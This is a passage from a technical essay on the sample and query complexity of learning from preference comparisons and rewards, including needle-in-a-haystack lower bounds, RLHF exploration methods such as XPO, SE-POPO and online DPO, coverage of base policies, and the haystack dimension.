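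When the reward gap is small, the constant becomes large, and the proof with a targetless world gives a better bound than the stakes do. Each comparison involves two responses, so the average response takes part in 2q/N comparisons, which replaces q/N in the formula for noisy scores. If the target wins 60% of its comparisons (a reward gap of about 0.41), succeeding two-thirds of the time on 1,000 responses requires at least about 21,700 comparisons. For small gaps, the target's advantage over a coin flip is about a quarter of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the bound.

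### Rankings

Some annotators rank several responses at once. If a ranking covers K responses and the target always comes first, the list argument limits average success to (Kq + 1)/N after q rankings. The stakes argument again gives a tighter bound, ((K − 1)q + 1)/N. In a random order each response has a 1/K chance of coming first, so the winner's stake is multiplied by K, and each ranking raises the expected total by at most K − 1. A learner achieves this bound by keeping the top response from each ranking and ranking it against K − 1 new ones.

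For 1,000 responses and rankings of ten, a two-thirds chance of success takes 74 rankings, and certainty takes 111. A ranking of ten contains 45 pairwise comparisons, but here it replaces only nine, because the order among the unrewarded responses is random. Ranking in tens doesn't reduce the reading either, since an annotator who remembers the current winner reads 667 different responses for a two-thirds chance of success, whether in pairs or in tens.

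Noise affects rankings more as they get longer. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, a target with a reward advantage of 5 comes first among ten responses 94% of the time. With an advantage of 1, it comes first only 23% of the time.

### Turning preferences back into rewards

The needle family is unusually simple, but learning from preferences need not be much harder than learning from rewards in more general settings either. Wang and colleagues prove this with a reduction. They take a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards and supply those rewards from comparisons. When their procedure cannot infer a reward from existing data, it asks the judge to compare the new response many times with one fixed response, generated by a random policy at the start. The share of wins then gives the difference in reward.

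The learning algorithm interacts with its environment exactly as often as it would with true rewards. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most of order d²/(α²g²). Here g is the error that the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into win probabilities. The eluder dimension d is the length of the longest sequence of responses in which each can still provide information that the earlier ones did not. In the needle family, d is close to N because every response is a possible target until the learner tests it. The theorem therefore gives an upper limit of about N² comparisons on this family, which is above the counting bound and far more than a tournament needs.

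Noise in the judge's choices can help a learner compare policies. Suppose one policy always produces a middling response, and another produces an excellent or a terrible one with equal probability. If the judge always prefers the better response, the learner can rank the three responses but can't tell which policy has the higher average reward. If the judge sometimes picks the worse response, and does so less often when the difference in reward is large, the learner can also infer the sizes of the differences from the win rates. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify when the judge never errs, or when the learner does not know how win probabilities depend on rewards. The needle family avoids this difficulty because a learner only has to find the top response.

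Their second reduction drops the reward function. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no assignment of rewards can produce this. The learner instead looks for a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Wang and colleagues turn this search into a two-player game, which existing algorithms for games can solve. If the judge looks only at how an interaction ends, two copies of a suitable single-player algorithm can learn independently.

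### Weak opponents and large reward ranges

The factor 1/α² in the first reduction grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because the Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat when one response is far better than the other. The factor is about 26 if rewards can differ by at most 1, about 22,600 if they can differ by up to 5, and about 485 million if they can differ by up to 10.

This difficulty does not depend on the number of candidates. If three responses have rewards of 0, 8 and 10, the response worth 8 loses to the one worth 0 about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the response worth 10 loses to it about once in 22,000. A learner that compares the two better responses only with the worst one needs thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. If it compares them directly, the response worth 10 wins 88% of the time, so a handful of comparisons is enough. In the needle family, by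 contrast, a larger reward gap makes the search easier, because the target loses fewer comparisons.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the exponential sample complexity of earlier online methods to this flat part of the curve. There, an error in a predicted win probability can correspond to a reward error larger by a factor of order exp(R_max), where R_max is the width of the reward range. The guarantees for XPO and similar methods all included such a factor, and Xie and colleagues had left open whether any efficient method could avoid it. A wide range is plausible for language models, since a question with one correct answer can produce nearly unanimous preferences. If one response wins 99.9% of the time, the Bradley–Terry rewards differ by 6.9.

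Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, remedies this by repeatedly improving the opponent, starting with the base policy. In each round, the current policy generates one response, the opponent generates the other, and the judge compares them. Training includes a bonus for exploring responses that might win more often, whereas XPO's bonus favours responses that might have a high reward. At the end of each stage, the trained policy becomes the opponent for the next.

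Even a very poor opponent is useful at first. If the best policy beats it almost every time, a policy that learns to win nearly as often must exceed the opponent's reward by at least a constant amount. Using each learned policy as the next opponent brings the opponent close to the best policy after about R_max stages. Once a response's reward is no more than 1 above the opponent's, its win probability is sensitive to changes in reward. Chen and colleagues prove that a response's shortfall in reward is then at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win probability.

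Their final bound on the number of samples is proportional to R_max⁷/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. It also depends on the number of features that describe the preferences and requires a KL penalty that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. R_max⁷ is larger than exp(R_max) until R_max passes about 21, so the theorem is better evidence of a saving at very wide reward ranges than at moderate ones.

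Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. On new prompts from the training distribution, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge, the length-adjusted scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, in the same order. The gains are modest, and the experiments do not test the claim about exponential growth in the number of samples needed, because they left out part of the bonus to reduce computing time and did not vary the reward range.

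A separate experiment tested the mechanism more directly. Using iterative DPO, Chen and colleagues compared drawing both responses from the current policy with drawing one of them from the base policy. After the third round, the resulting models beat the base policy 91.2% and 89.4% of the time, respectively. A policy learns little from more comparisons when it already wins nearly all of them, and Chen and colleagues report that the rewards of the second model's responses hardly changed between the second and third rounds, while those of the first improved clearly.

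### Optimism about the wrong responses

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that for some methods the exponential factor in the guarantee reflects a real delay, not just a loose proof. These methods are *optimistic*, meaning they act as if uncertain rewards were as high as the data allow. Optimism works well with ordinary scores because a learner that overestimates a response will try it and discover the mistake. With comparisons, what it learns depends on the other response in the pair.

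One of the methods is VPO, a relative of XPO. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so VPO measures every reward relative to the average under a fixed calibration policy. In Li and Yan's example, there are three responses, a₀ with a reward of 1 and a₁ and a₂ with rewards of 0. The base policy is uniform, and the calibration policy chooses a₀ more than half the time. VPO draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy.

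With probability 4/9, the first comparison does not include a₀. VPO then has no data comparing a₀ with a₁ or a₂, and its optimistic estimate puts at least one of them above a₀ by the maximum amount, r_max. The resulting KL-penalised policy gives a₀ a probability of at most exp(−r_max/β). The next comparison is therefore almost certainly between a₁ and a₂ again, which leaves the uncertainty about a₀ unchanged. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 0.16, the policy stays at least 1/2 below the best attainable objective in every round from 2 to exp(r_max/β)/2. For r_max = 1, this is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and more than 240 million at β = 0.05.

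This lower bound applies to one algorithm. A different learner would solve the same problem by comparing each of the three pairs a few times. The needle bounds apply to every learner, so a learner cannot avoid them by choosing comparisons better.

Li and Yan show that drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy also fails if the calibration policy is fixed and poor. This sampling is meant to make each comparison address the uncertainty that attracted the learner. Their second example has rewards of 0, r_max and r_max − 2, which are the earlier rewards of 0, 10 and 8 when r_max = 10. The base policy nearly always produces the worst response and also serves as the calibration policy. Both good responses beat the bad one almost every time, and an optimistic learner rates them equally. If the base policy gives each good response a probability of 1/10,000,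 the method has at least a 1/64 chance of remaining measurably below the best policy for 10,000 rounds. The guaranteed loss is only 0.01 per round, so this example is weaker evidence than the first.

Li and Yan's own method replaces the fixed calibration policy with the latest policy in each round, and compares a response from the newest policy with one from its predecessor. Like SE-POPO, it improves the opponent as it learns, but it updates the opponent every round and allows β to stay fixed. Its regret after T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential dependence on the reward range. The exponent is 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 1, compared with 0.5 in the earlier guarantees. Li and Yan conjecture that any method that avoids the exponential factor must have a larger exponent of this kind.

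Neither remedy makes a needle easier to find. Li and Yan's regret bound contains the square of the number of responses. Chen and colleagues' bound depends on the number of features instead, but describing the needle family's preferences directly takes one feature per response.

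## Starting from a trained model that rarely produces the target

A language model in training usually submits responses that it samples, and its base policy makes some of them far likelier than others. The target's probability under the base policy, p, then takes the place of the count N. If a learner draws q responses independently from the base policy, each one is the target with probability p, so

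P(the target appears within q draws) = 1 − (1 − p)^q ≤ qp.

If the base policy produces the target with probability p, the target first appears after 1/p draws on average. When the base policy is uniform over N responses, p is 1/N, and the results match the earlier figures for random draws with repeats. For other base policies, the number of draws needed depends only on p. If p is one in a million, 10,000 draws have at most a 1% chance of finding the target, and a two-thirds chance takes about 1.1 million draws, whether there are two possible responses or 10¹⁰⁰.

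### Which targets are worth finding

A small p also makes the target expensive to adopt under the KL penalty. Suppose the target earns R and every other response earns 0. In the best penalised policy, π*, the target's weight again grows by a factor of exp(R/β), so before rescaling the weights add up to

Z = 1 − p + p · exp(R/β),

and the target's probability under π* is p · exp(R/β)/Z.

To check that no other policy does better, we can rearrange the definition of π* to give r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

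J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*, so the maximum value is β log Z. The base policy has value pR, which is negligible for a rare target, so the maximum gain is approximately β log(1 − p + p · exp(R/β)).

Foster and colleagues define the *coverage coefficient* as the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). With one target, the largest ratio is the target's own, exp(R/β)/Z. Its inverse is easier to read:

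1/C = p + (1 − p) · exp(−R/β).

The right-hand side is at least p and at least exp(−R/β), so C is at most the smaller of 1/p and exp(R/β). C is also at least half of that smaller value. The table illustrates both limits for a target with a reward of 1 and a base probability of one in a million.

| β | Target's probability under the best policy | Gain over the base policy | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
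| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.00003 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.002 | 21,600 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 0.067 | 615,000 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.31 | 998,000 |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 0.72 | 1,000,000 |

A policy that always outputs the target earns R and incurs a penalty of β log(1/p), so its net gain is zero when R = β log(1/p). For R = 1 and p = 1/1,000,000, log(1/p) is 13.8, which puts this threshold near β = 0.072. If R is smaller than β log(1/p), the target is hardly worth finding, because the gain is at most β log 2 and shrinks quickly as p falls. If R is larger, the gain is close to R − β log(1/p).

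*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard implementations set the penalty weight β between 0.01 and 0.1. For a reward of 1, the break-even probability is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. The objective therefore rewards finding a one-in-a-million response at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.1. Lower bounds contain the smaller of two quantities because a target above the break-even probability takes about 1/p draws to find, while a learner that ignores a target far below it loses almost nothing.

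### A passive learner with two responses

Online DPO updates its policy after every comparison, so it does not keep sampling from the base policy. Xie and colleagues prove that it can still get stuck. They call its exploration *passive* because it samples from its current policy and has no mechanism that favours unfamiliar responses. Their example needs only two responses, a with reward 1 and b with reward 1/2. The base policy produces a with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)) and b otherwise. The learner has to choose between the base policy and the best penalised policy.

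In the first round, the learner draws two responses from the base policy. With probability (1 − p)², both are b, so the annotator compares b with itself. DPO's loss depends on how a policy shifts one response's probability relative to the other's, so for an identical pair the loss is log 2 under every policy. Both policies therefore fit the data equally well. The proof breaks the tie in favour of the base policy, so the next round starts from the same position. The probability that a never appears in T rounds is (1 − p)^(2T), which is about 1/e, or 37%, when T = 1/(2p) = ½ exp(1/(8β)).

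Until a appears, the learner keeps the base policy, whose average reward is (1 + p)/2. A policy that always outputs a gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of β log(1/p), which equals 1/8. The base policy is therefore worse by at least (1 − p)/2 − 1/8, which is at least 1/8 when p is at most 1/2. The theorem's condition that β be below about 0.087 ensures that p is this small.

At β = 0.01, the base policy produces the response a about once in 268,000 draws. Each round uses two draws, so the delay of about 134,000 rounds matches the average wait of 1/p draws, where p is the probability of drawing a. The true shortfall is 0.375, three times the guaranteed shortfall.

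The delay depends heavily on β. At β = 0.05 the stated formula gives only six rounds, but the theorem's constants are loose. If the base probability of a is instead exp(−7.4), about 1 in 1,600, the shortfall at this β still exceeds 1/8 and the delay grows to about 800 rounds.

The rule for ties is somewhat suspect, because a learner that broke ties the other way would have the best policy after one round. But it would succeed only because the class contains just one other policy. Gradient training also behaves like the proof's rule, since comparing a response with itself gives a zero gradient.

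A learner that can choose what to submit would compare a with b directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model a wins 62% of the time, so fewer than 100 comparisons identify the better response with 99% reliability, however small p is. With two candidates the counting bound is trivial, and the delay comes entirely from passive sampling. The proof supports a narrower result than the one Kim and colleagues describe, which is a limit on any learner that starts from the base policy. XPO explores deliberately and, under suitable assumptions, avoids the dependence on p.

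Deliberate exploration can still take many queries when the learner has to sample its responses, even if it can sample from any policy in a class that includes more than the base policy. In Foster and colleagues' lower bound for this case, the hidden response is rare under every policy except those whose parameters already point almost directly at it. The learner can search through the parameters, which takes exponentially many attempts when there are enough parameters, or it can draw about C responses from the base policy. Every learner in their framework must therefore either submit at least an eighth of all the responses for judgement or make on the order of min(C, exp(1/(2β))) sampling queries. This theorem does not show that the two-response example is hard, because an eighth of two responses is less than one query.

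### When the base policy has the right odds

A base policy's confidence varies from prompt to prompt, and so does p. Suppose its confidence is accurate, so that response i is the target with exactly the probability p_i that the base policy gives it. Learners with such a prior might seem to have an easy search. But once the target is i, finding it takes 1/p_i draws on average, and the overall average is

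Σ p_i × (1/p_i) = N,

provided every response has some probability. A response that is half as likely takes twice as long to find and is the target half as often, so each response adds exactly 1 to the total. Uniform draws, which ignore the prior, also take N on average.

The median search can be much shorter than the mean. For example, a model might assign probability 1/2 to one of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 binary choices and divide the rest equally among the others. If the target is drawn from the same distribution, half the time it is the most likely combination, which takes two draws on average to find. Otherwise, the search takes about 2.1 million draws on average. Overall, the mean is exactly 1,048,576 draws and the median is 17.

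The success rate rises to almost 50% within ten draws and then hardly increases. The learner needs about 468,000 draws to reach 60%. A developer who measured only the first hundred draws would see a model that answers half the prompts, with little sign of how many draws the other half would take.

Other ways of using the same prior give different results:

| Search method | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
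| Draw from the base policy | 17 | 1,048,576 |
| Draw uniformly | 727,000 | 1,048,576 |
| Draw in proportion to the square root of p_i | 5,400 | 525,000 |
| Test in order of probability, without repeats | 1 | 262,145 |

The square-root rule has the lowest mean number of draws of any fixed sampling distribution, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It samples the most likely response less often, since it would find that one quickly anyway, and samples the rest more often. The ordered search has an even lower mean, but it requires a list of the responses.

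This cancellation affects how to measure a base policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines response coverage as the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the total probability of all the best responses to a prompt. The paper shows that if this average is C, sampling C/ε responses per prompt and keeping the best one fails on at most a fraction ε of prompts. For a base policy with accurate odds and one target per prompt, C equals N, which is astronomically large for text. Accurate odds are therefore not enough for a moderate C, which requires that prompts with extremely rare targets be almost absent. If one prompt in a million has p = 10⁻¹², that prompt alone adds a million to the average.

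### How pre-training makes good responses likely

Counting the difficult prompts gives a measure that is less sensitive to a few extreme cases than averaging the number of samples each prompt needs. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of this kind, the *coverage profile*. For a budget of M samples, this is the probability that a response drawn from a comparison policy is at least M times as likely under that policy as under the model. If the comparison policy always outputs the target, the profile is the share of prompts on which p is at most 1/M. In the example with one favourite, it equals one half for every budget from 3 to about 2.1 million, then drops to zero. The paper proves that drawing on the order of M responses and keeping the best one falls short of the comparison policy by an amount on the order of the profile.

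Pre-training does not optimise this quantity directly. It trains a model to predict the next token, which amounts to maximising the probability the model gives the training texts. The usual measure of success is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of that probability. Cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence between the data and the model only by a constant, and a low divergence implies good coverage because the profile at M is at most KL/log(M/e).

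This route gives very poor guarantees for long texts. Reducing the profile to ε requires about exp(KL/ε) samples, and the KL divergence over a whole response can grow in proportion to the response's length. With a divergence of 10 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires more than 10⁴³ samples.

*The Coverage Principle* shows that coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose a response makes up 0.1% of the data and the training set has 500 examples. The training set has about a 61% chance of not containing the response, in which case the best-fitting model gives it probability zero. The divergence is then infinite because the logarithm of zero is unbounded, but the model misses only 0.1% of the data. A common response would almost certainly have appeared in the training set.

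The general theorem follows from how the logarithmic loss penalizes probabilities that are too low. If a model makes a training example M times less likely than the true distribution does, its loss on that example is higher by log M. A model that does this on many examples therefore fits the training set worse than the true distribution, so maximum likelihood would not select it. The resulting bound on the profile is inversely proportional to the number of training examples for simple classes of models, does not explicitly depend on response length, and partly improves as M grows. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true distribution, but the paper also has results for classes that do not.

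Ordinary training may not find the best-fitting model. For a class of models with fixed features, the paper proves that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent can produce a model whose coverage worsens as responses get longer. Normalising the size of each gradient step removes this dependence on length.

In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept improving during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. At large sample budgets, the coverage profile predicted pass@k better than the divergence did. The final divergence grew in proportion to response length, while coverage stayed about the same.

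For a needle, the important assumption is that the training data contain successful responses with at least some fixed probability. If the data distribution produces a correct answer 10% of the time, then a model that covers all but a fraction ε of that distribution fails on about 10ε of the task. The assumption fails for a proof that no one has written. The bound also allows the model to miss rare responses that are absent from the training set, because they make up little of the data distribution, and the target of a search may be one of them. The theorem can explain why a pre-trained model has a workable p on familiar kinds of problem, but it gives no lower limit on p for a new kind.

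### Coverage that changes during training

Preference training also changes p. Kim and colleagues analyse online DPO with a batch of comparisons in each round. If the first batch is large enough to contain some information about the better responses, the next policy produces them more often. The batch sampled from that policy is then more informative, so the improvement compounds.

Once the batch size passes a threshold set by the base policy's coverage C, the online learner's error provably shrinks by a constant factor each round, down to a limit set by the batch size. This version of coverage is based on features and can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio. In the worst case, an offline learner, which draws all its pairs from the base policy, needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε. The online learner needs roughly the larger of C log(1/ε) and 1/ε².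 If we ignore constants and the number of features, a coverage of one million and an error of 0.01 mean ten billion comparisons offline and fewer than ten million online.

The saving in comparisons comes after the learner has begun to see good responses. Both learners need about C comparisons before that, which Kim and colleagues regard as unavoidable when sampling from the base policy. This is consistent with the two-response example, where the whole delay occurs before response a first appears. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, they show that a learner can use a large first batch, smaller batches as coverage improves, and a large last batch for precision. They also propose mixing the policy's own samples with responses from a fixed design computed in advance. This removes the dependence on coverage, but building the design requires knowing the responses' features.

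Training can also make coverage worse. Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, the basic method behind many reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, which makes responses more likely in proportion to their rewards. They construct a problem in which the base policy produces the best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE reduces that probability to an exponentially small level before it recovers, so training takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall. The average reward rises throughout. The slowdown occurs even with exact gradients, so more samples per step would not fix it.

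A REINFORCE step can make the best response less likely. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has probability 1/6, a runner-up earns 0.9 and has probability 1/2, and a very large number of responses that earn 0 share the remaining third. The average reward is 0.617. The step changes each response's score, which softmax converts to a probability, in proportion to the response's probability times its reward above the average. This product is 0.064 for the best response and 0.142 for the runner-up. A response's probability rises only if its product exceeds the probability-weighted average, here 0.081, so the best response's probability falls. The runner-up's score rises more, despite its lower reward, because the policy already produces it three times as often.

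A KL penalty towards the base policy does not prevent this collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the final policy to come within ε of the highest reward, and a weak penalty has little effect until the best response has already become very rare. Huang and colleagues instead use a stronger penalty and periodically replace the base policy in it with the latest policy, so that the limited changes made at each stage add up. For policies built on fixed pre-trained features, they prove that several common algorithms with such resets need a number of samples and gradient steps governed by the base policy's coverage. The resets keep a good starting p from collapsing, but they do not shorten the initial search when p is tiny.

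Repeated resets also change the objective. Kim and colleagues point out that if each stage finds its best penalised policy, K stages multiply a response's base probability by exp(KR/β), which is the same as dividing β by K. For the one-in-a-million target with a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the first stage raises its probability to 2.2% and the second to 99.8%. Huang and colleagues want this outcome because they measure success by reward alone. Kim and colleagues want the policy to match the original penalised optimum, so they object that repeated resets eventually concentrate all the probability on the response with the highest reward.

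## Rewards that share features across responses

A good base policy shortens the search by making the target more likely. Rewards can also shorten it if the reward for one response gives information about others. Suppose the learner knows an ordering of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 binary choices, and a wrong response earns 0.2 if the target comes later in the order and 0.1 if it comes earlier. The learner can submit the middle response, drop the half that the reward rules out, and repeat. This identifies the target within 20 queries, while a learner in the needle family needs about 524,000 on average.

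Rewards can also depend on features that many responses share. A reward is *linear in d features* if each response y comes with a known list of d numbers, φ(y), and

r(y) = ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y)

for some unknown weights θ. Each exact reward then gives one linear equation in d unknowns. After querying d responses with linearly independent features, the learner can solve for θ and calculate the reward of every other response. As Hanneke and Yang, in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, point out, the cost of learning then depends on d instead of the number of responses. The earlier judge who counted correct choices gave a linear reward, with one feature for each of the 20 choices and one for a constant.

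The needle family's rewards are linear in a set of features only if there are at least as many features as responses. With N responses, we can write the rewards as a table with a row for each possible target and a column for each response. The table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank is N. If the rewards are linear in d features, the table's rank is at most d, so d must be at least N. When a response consists of 20 binary choices, an exact linear description needs at least 1,048,576 features.

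### The haystack dimension

The haystack dimension of Amin and colleagues puts the ordered responses and the needle family on one scale. For a set F of possible reward functions and a query y, let

ρ(F, y) = min over v of |{f in F : y maximises f, or f(y) ≠ v}| / |F|.

This is the guaranteed fraction in the earlier definition. The haystack dimension is its inverse for the best query on the hardest subset.

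The needle family has dimension N because a query that misses the needle rules out only one function. For the ordered responses, a query near the middle of any subset rules out at least half of it, so the dimension is 2 however many responses there are.

Amin and colleagues' greedy algorithm makes the query with the largest ρ. It then drops the functions that the observed reward contradicts and the functions that the submitted response maximises. Some of the functions in the second group may still fit all the data, but if one of them is correct, the learner has already submitted its best response. Each query removes at least a fraction 1/HD of the remaining functions, where HD is the haystack dimension, so none remain after HD × ln|F| queries. For the ordered responses, this guarantees success within 27 queries.

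The learner does not always have to identify the reward function. In one of the paper's examples, querying n informative inputs reveals which group of c responses contains the target. The learner can then test the responses in that group, which brings the total to at most n + c queries and leaves much of the function unknown.

No learner can do much better than the greedy algorithm. Amin and colleagues prove that every learner, including a randomised one, needs at least HD/6 queries on average in the worst case. They draw the reward function from the hardest subset and follow the least helpful rewards. Let δ_t be the largest share of the remaining functions that a query in round t is certain to remove. A query that removes a large share in round t + 1 would also have removed a substantial share in round t, so

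(1 − δ_t) δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t.

The share can therefore grow only slowly. After 0.268 × HD rounds, the learner still has at least a 63% chance of not having found the maximum, so the average number of rounds needed is at least the product of these two numbers, which is slightly more than HD/6. For the needle family with 20 binary choices, the true average is 524,288.5 queries, between the lower bound of about 175,000 and the upper bound of about 14.5 million.

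A reward function can be easy to predict and still hard to maximise. The *VC dimension* of a family of functions is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s, and it determines how many random examples a learner needs to predict such functions well. The needle family has a VC dimension of 1, because no function in it gives a 1 to two different responses. Amin and colleagues give it as 2, but this doesn't affect their point. A learner that always predicts a reward of 0 is almost always right, but it is no closer to finding the high-reward response.

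The haystack dimension does not account for noise. Amin and colleagues construct a family with a small, fixed haystack dimension in which the informative inputs return a reward with probability ε or 2ε. A learner must either make on the order of 1/ε queries to use this information or search for the target directly.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

Real rewards are unlikely to be exactly linear in a short list of features. A weaker assumption is that some linear function comes within ε of the reward of every response. With this seemingly small change, a learner can again need many queries to find a rare high-reward response.

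Give each response a direction, meaning a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The inner product of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. For two random directions, a standard bound gives

P(inner product > t) ≤ exp(−dt²/2).

With d = 1,000 and t = 0.3, this is exp(−45), or about 1 in 3.5 × 10¹⁹. The same limit applies to inner products below −0.3.

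N random directions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the pairs' failure probabilities. This sum is at most N(N − 1) × exp(−45), which is less than 1 if N is at most exp(22.5), or about 5.9 billion. There is then some chance that no pair fails, so there is a set of about 5.9 billion directions whose pairwise inner products all lie between −0.3 and 0.3.

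These directions can serve as the features φ(y) of 5.9 billion responses. If response a is the target, the weights θ = φ(a) predict a reward of 1 for it and between −0.3 and 0.3 for every other response. The true rewards are 1 for the target and 0 for the others, so the predictions are off by at most 0.3. Dividing all the weights by 1.3 reduces the largest error to 0.23.

The features do not help the learner, because they are the same whichever response is the target. The judge still returns 0 for every miss, so the counting proof still applies, and the learner needs about 3.9 billion queries for a two-thirds chance of success. If the rewards were exactly linear in the same 1,000 features, 1,000 queries would be enough to determine every reward.

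For an error of ε, the argument gives exp(dε²/4) directions, so the number depends heavily on ε. In 1,000 dimensions, it is about 22,000 for an error of 0.2 but only 12 for an error of 0.1, which is fewer than the 1,000 directions that can be exactly perpendicular.

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Simon Du, Sham Kakade, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang used nearly orthogonal features to prove exponential lower bounds for reinforcement learning. Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz replied in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*. They agreed that finding a response within a small multiple of ε of the best can require testing nearly every response, but proved that a few queries are enough to come within about ε√d of the best.

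The factor √d arises because errors combine when the learner predicts the rewards of untested responses. The learner fits weights to the responses it has tested, so each prediction is a weighted combination of their rewards, each of which may be off by ε. A theorem of Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz guarantees a choice of test responses for which the combined error is at most ε√d. Every prediction is then within ε(1 + √d) of the true reward, and the response with the highest prediction falls short of the best by at most twice that amount. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most about 0.065. With ε = 0.3, the bound is about 20, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

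Features therefore help only if the linear approximation is accurate enough for the number of features. With 1,000 features, an error of 0.3 in a reward between 0 and 1 is large enough to hide one target among billions of responses.

### One neuron with a threshold

Without any approximation error, a very small neural network can represent the same needle. Using the 5.9 billion directions again, define

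r(y) = max(0, ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ − 0.3) / 0.7.

This is a single ReLU unit, a standard component of neural networks that outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold and then rises linearly. If θ is the target's direction, the target earns 1 and every other response earns exactly 0. The unit has only 1,000 weights, so having few parameters does not guarantee an easy search.

Suppose the learner may submit any direction, including those not assigned to a response. Directions close to the target's now earn a partial reward, but a random direction earns more than 0 with probability at most exp(−45). In *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Kefan Dong, Jiaqi Yang and Tengyu Ma similarly proved that finding the best action can be intractable even for a one-layer network with noise-free rewards. They proposed aiming for a local maximum instead, which their algorithm can reach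 with far fewer queries. However, every point on the flat part of the ReLU reward is a local maximum, so a learner can reach one while earning 0.

The difficulty comes from the threshold. If the reward is max(0, ⟨θ, u⟩) for a submitted direction u, about half of all directions earn a positive reward. The learner can submit each of the 1,000 coordinate directions and its opposite. At most one of each pair earns a positive reward, which gives the size of the corresponding weight, so the learner finds θ exactly in at most 2,000 queries.

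### A hint that defeats most dimensions

Theorists would like a single number that determines whether a family of reward functions is easy to search, as the VC dimension does for learning to classify. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, prove that no *combinatorial dimension* can do this, even for finite families. They call a dimension combinatorial if, whenever it is at least d, a finite set of responses and the rewards the functions give them are enough to prove it. The VC dimension and the eluder dimension both have this property.

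The proof starts with a family whose dimension is at least d and a finite set of responses that proves this. It then changes the reward of a response outside the set so that this reward encodes the location of the maximum. The set still proves that the dimension is at least d, but two queries are now enough, however large d is. The learner queries the altered response to find the location of the maximum, then submits the best response.

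In the sealed-answers game, the hint could be a 1,001st answer that earns a thousandth of the target's number. If the target is 417, the extra answer earns 0.417. The haystack dimension then falls from 1,000 to 2, because querying the extra answer leaves only one possible target. It can fall because its definition depends on every available query, so it is not a combinatorial dimension in the sense of the theorem. However, the upper and lower bounds it gives on the number of queries can differ by a factor of order log|F|.

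The hint relies on an exact reward. Suppose every reward includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reading the third decimal place with 95% reliability then takes about 154,000 queries to the extra answer, far more than the 1,000 queries needed to test every answer once. A learner could instead combine the two methods, using about 34 queries to the extra answer to narrow the target to 67 candidates and then testing those. This takes about 100 queries in total, a tenth of the full search.

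Noise can have a larger effect in infinite families. Brukhim and colleagues show that some families need only one query when rewards are exact but become impossible to learn under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, characterise which families are learnable when the noise can be arbitrary. According to Brukhim and colleagues, Hanneke and Wang's upper and lower bounds can be exponentially far apart, and the result does not extend easily to Gaussian noise.

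Hanneke and Yang construct a family of reward functions on the real numbers for which the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that a learner exists. This cannot happen with a finite set of responses and exact rewards, because a learner can test every response. Texts of limited length form a finite set, so the open question for them is how many queries a learner needs. Hanneke and Yang also show that a general measure of difficulty exists when rewards are restricted to 0 and 1, as in the needle family.

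### Few queries and a long calculation

Even when a few queries give enough information to locate the target, computing its location can take too long. Brukhim and colleagues construct a family in which two queries are enough to find the best response, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it unless RP = NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and RP contains those that randomised algorithms can solve quickly with a limited kind of error. Most researchers believe the two classes differ.

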